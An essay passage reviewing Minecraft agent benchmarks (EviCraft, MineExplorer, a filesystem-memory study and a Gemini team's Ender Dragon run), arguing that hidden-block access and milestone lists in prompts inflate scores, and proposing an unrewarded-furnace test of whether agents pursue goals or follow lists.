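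Yi and colleagues tested six models in ten worlds under two conditions, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 600 runs. Each run lasted one hour of game time. A run's score is the value of the most advanced milestone it reaches, so collecting more of the early items adds nothing. The 22 milestones range from a log (10 points) to an active portal to the End, the dimension where the game's final monster lives (300 points). The first eleven are the familiar items from log to diamond, except the stick.

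The models write short programs instead of pressing keys. These programs call ready-made commands, such as one that collects a given type of block. In most such systems, the command searches the game's memory for the nearest matching block, even if it is buried in solid rock, and walks the player to it. An agent that uses this command to collect diamond ore may therefore never have to look for it.

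In one condition, the commands can use every block in the area the game has loaded, as in most earlier systems. In the other, they can use only what the agent has recently seen or touched. This second condition is still generous, since the agent sees in all directions at once, even in the dark, and always knows what each block is.

| Model | Diamond, hidden blocks included | Diamond, by sight | Score by sight | Item types by sight |
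|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 90% | 32% | 139.6 | 118.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 94% | 40% | 137.8 | 93.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 76% | 32% | 136.4 | 69.0 |

Access to hidden blocks mattered more than the choice of model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, found a diamond in 72 per cent of its runs by sight, less often than any of these three mid-sized models did with access to hidden blocks. A reader who compared 72 per cent from one paper with 94 per cent from another would pick the wrong model.

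The problem hardly shows in the milestones before the diamond. Working by sight, the three models still made an iron pickaxe in 82 to 92 per cent of runs, because iron is common and often visible in caves. To find out why success dropped at the diamond, Yi and colleagues divided the route into stages and gave the DeepSeek model everything it needed at the start of each. In five stages with no hidden target, the model succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts by sight and 149 of 150 when it could also see hidden blocks. In five stages that required a search, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts by sight and 125 of 150 when it could see hidden blocks.

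The search was difficult but possible. Thirty people with the same commands and visible information as the model completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, while the model completed it 11 times. Doubling the time limit for full runs raised the model's diamond rate only from 32 to 46 per cent.

Agents that learned from rewards also struggle to find diamonds once they have an iron pickaxe. VPT's agent found a diamond in about a quarter of the episodes in which it had the pickaxe, and Dreamer 4 found one in one of 41. These agents have almost nothing in common with the language models in EviCraft except the game, so the difficulty probably lies in the search. The earlier milestones depend much more on knowing what to make next, which a language model has read about and a cloned agent can copy.

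The last column of the table comes from a second task, in which the agents had two hours to obtain as many different types of item as possible, in any order. The three models have similar milestone scores, within 3.2 points of each other out of 300, but very different ranges of skill. On this second task, the DeepSeek model obtained 72 per cent more types of item than the GLM model. Most of the difference came from items made from surface materials, which are mostly not among the milestones on the route to the diamond.

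### Half the milestones, a quarter of the tasks

Language models are trained on text about Minecraft, so a high score may reflect knowledge of the recipes more than reasoning. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this advantage. It starts with 3,382 small tasks and uses a language model to filter out those that depend on rules specific to Minecraft. The remaining 1,497 are combined into 813 larger tasks, which people checked.

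Each larger task has one to four steps, but the instruction doesn't mention all of them. For example, an agent told to mine a block may first have to notice that it needs a tool. The agent has three minutes and sees recent images of the game. A program checks a milestone for each step, so the benchmark reports both the share of milestones reached and the share of tasks completed.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models tested, completed 77.7 per cent of the one-step tasks. On tasks with two to four steps, it reached 55.0 per cent of the milestones but completed only 23.9 per cent of the tasks. On four-step tasks, it completed 12.3 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but the two measures can differ for any model, because an agent can do half the steps of nearly every task and still finish few of them.

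Milestones and task completion can rank models differently. On multi-step tasks, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4 per cent against 40.9) but completed fewer tasks (7.6 per cent against 9.8). That is 42 tasks against 54 out of 553, so the reversal could be chance.

Ju and colleagues also compared the milestones with human ratings. People watching recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 rated its performance close to 4 out of 5 on average when the program detected that it had reached all the milestones, and below 3 when it had reached none. This broad agreement supports using milestones as a measure of progress.

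One weakness is that the same Claude model judged which tasks needed Minecraft knowledge, helped build the larger tasks and then came first in the results. Ju and colleagues argue that the human checks and fixed scoring rules limit any bias. Their filter also can't remove a model's general knowledge of the game, such as what ore looks like.

### The list in the prompt

An agent can still be exposed to the milestones even if it isn't trained on them. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models a memory of searchable files for storing images, notes and small programs. With this memory, GPT-6 Astra reached all ten milestones on the way to a diamond in each of three runs, compared with an average of 6.3 without a lasting memory. On a list of 24 milestones that ends with killing the Ender Dragon, it reached 16.

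At every turn, the prompt listed the milestones, the ones the agent had already reached and the number of steps it had left. It also defined the score as the number of milestones reached in any order, and included the advice to "bank whichever are already within reach". No reward had changed the network, but the prompt specified exactly what would count. The results are therefore much better evidence of how well the agent can follow a list than of whether it would have chosen those steps itself. The instructions for EviCraft's agents named only three of the 22 milestones.

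Su and colleagues also measured whether skills from one task help with another, which milestone scores normally leave out. While working towards the usual milestones, agents had written small programs for actions such as cutting a staircase into rock. The researchers set new agents three goals that weren't among those milestones and gave only some of the agents the programs. All the agents succeeded, but the ones with the programs were faster.

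| New goal | Steps without the programs | Steps with them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron shield | 2,422 | 1,705 | 30% |
| Cook meat | 640 | 476 | 26% |
| Dig up to the surface from deep underground | 2,010 | 1,867 | 7% |

The saving was smallest, at 7 per cent, for digging upwards. The example programs given to all the agents could only dig down or horizontally. With five runs per condition, a difference that small may be chance. The savings for the shield and the meat are better evidence that some of what an agent learns on the way to a diamond is useful for other tasks.

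Another of their experiments shows why new worlds matter. They asked agents to mine iron, diamond or gold, using notes from an earlier agent that had explored the same world. Agents with the full notes succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, compared with 1 of 12 for agents without notes. The benefit came almost entirely from notes that recorded where the ore was. Agents whose notes ended before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than agents with no notes. In a new world, even the full notes would have been of little use for this task.

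### A dragon instead of a list

Faldor and colleagues gave the four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon one goal and no list of items. The agents could pursue that goal by any means that survival mode allows, and success was a single event in the server's log.

A goal of this kind tests whether agents can use what they collect, which milestone scores mostly don't measure. The team needed twelve Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and open the portal there. One agent threw two of them from different places, recorded their flight paths and calculated that the lines crossed at a point 43 metres from the portal room. An inventory check would have given the same score if the agent had stored the Eyes in a chest and never used them.

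The agents also solved a problem they had no instructions for. The dragon kept recovering its health from crystals on top of tall pillars. After about 21 hours, one agent realised this and suggested stacking dirt to climb up beside each pillar and punching the crystal. The team destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last was destroyed.

It is less clear how much of this the agents worked out themselves. The internet is full of guides to killing the dragon, and Faldor and colleagues say the model knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The Gemini team could have learned the route to the dragon from this written knowledge, much as a trained agent such as DreamerV3 got the route to the diamond from milestone rewards. The researchers therefore didn't need to write a list of milestones.

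The tools also helped. Mineflayer, the software library through which the agents acted, gives them information about blocks behind solid rock and even the dragon's internal state, and a plug-in finds paths around obstacles. In EviCraft, commands that reveal blocks through rock more than doubled the diamond rates of the mid-sized models. The team's early diamonds are therefore weak evidence that it could have found them by looking.

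This was also a single run, so it can't show how often such a team would succeed. It was played on Easy difficulty, and the players died 605 times. Even so, it is strong evidence that general-purpose models with no rewards for items can keep working towards a distant goal for more than a day, recover from hundreds of failures and divide the work among themselves. The milestone scores of trained agents could never show this.

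### An item that earns nothing

A more direct test would be to reward an agent for every item on the usual list except one. The furnace is a good choice because an agent needs it to make iron ingots but gets nothing else from it. Researchers could then measure whether the agent still makes furnaces, whether it uses them sensibly, and whether its skills help with a goal that was never on the list.

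Agents already handle small gaps between rewards. DreamerV3 earns a reward for its first cobblestone, but not for the next two it needs for a stone pickaxe or for placing its crafting table. Leaving the furnace unrewarded would create a somewhat bigger gap. If an agent smelts its first ingot 100 steps after making the furnace, the ingot's one-point reward, at DreamerV3's discount factor, is still worth 0.74 points at the step when the agent makes the furnace. An agent that has once made an ingot should therefore learn to value furnaces.

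Making the first ingot is harder without a reward for the furnace. Suppose again that an agent has a 1 per cent chance per episode of stumbling on each next item. If the furnace is rewarded, the agent needs about 200 episodes to get a furnace and then an ingot, plus time to learn each step. Otherwise it has to get both by luck in the same episode, which takes about 10,000 episodes, so an agent that failed might just have been unlucky. Researchers should therefore also train an agent on the full list, then stop rewarding the furnace and continue training. If the agent makes furnaces because they lead to ingots, it should keep making them. It should gradually stop making items that don't lead to other rewards once their own reward is removed, such as the torches that VPT's agent made but rarely placed.

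| Question | Change to the game | Result that would suggest more than list-following |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent make the item? | The furnace earns nothing during training | It makes furnaces and ingots about as often as an agent trained on the full list |
| Does it know what the item is for? | It starts the test with three iron ingots | It makes the iron pickaxe and doesn't build a furnace |
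| Can it pursue a new goal? | A shield starts to earn a reward, and the old items stop | It learns to make shields with much less practice than a new agent |

The test in the second row adapts the maze with too many keys. An agent that starts with three ingots does not need a furnace to make its pickaxe. If it builds one anyway, it has probably learned a fixed order of steps. If it makes neither the furnace nor the pickaxe, the unfamiliar start may have confused it, which would be a failure of skill and not evidence about its goal.

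A shield needs an iron ingot and some planks, so an agent that can make an iron pickaxe already has nearly all the skills to make one. VPT's and Dreamer 4's agents could do so through the game's menus. DreamerV3's agent has no command for making a shield, so the researchers would have to include one from the start of training, without rewarding its use. They would also have to compare the trained agent with an untrained one, because otherwise fast learning might only show that shields are easy to make. Each version would need several training runs.

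Leaving out a reward would not affect a language model, because it isn't training on rewards. A comparable test would change a recipe, for example by making a furnace require clay instead of cobblestone. An agent that relied on what it had read would try the old recipe, and the test would measure how soon it noticed the change and found the new one.

No published study appears to include the whole test. Baker and colleagues didn't train a version of their agent without the torch reward. The researchers who retrained VPT for survival changed the goal but had no new agent for comparison. Su and colleagues came closest on the third question by using new goals and a control group, but their agents were language models never trained on the milestone rewards.
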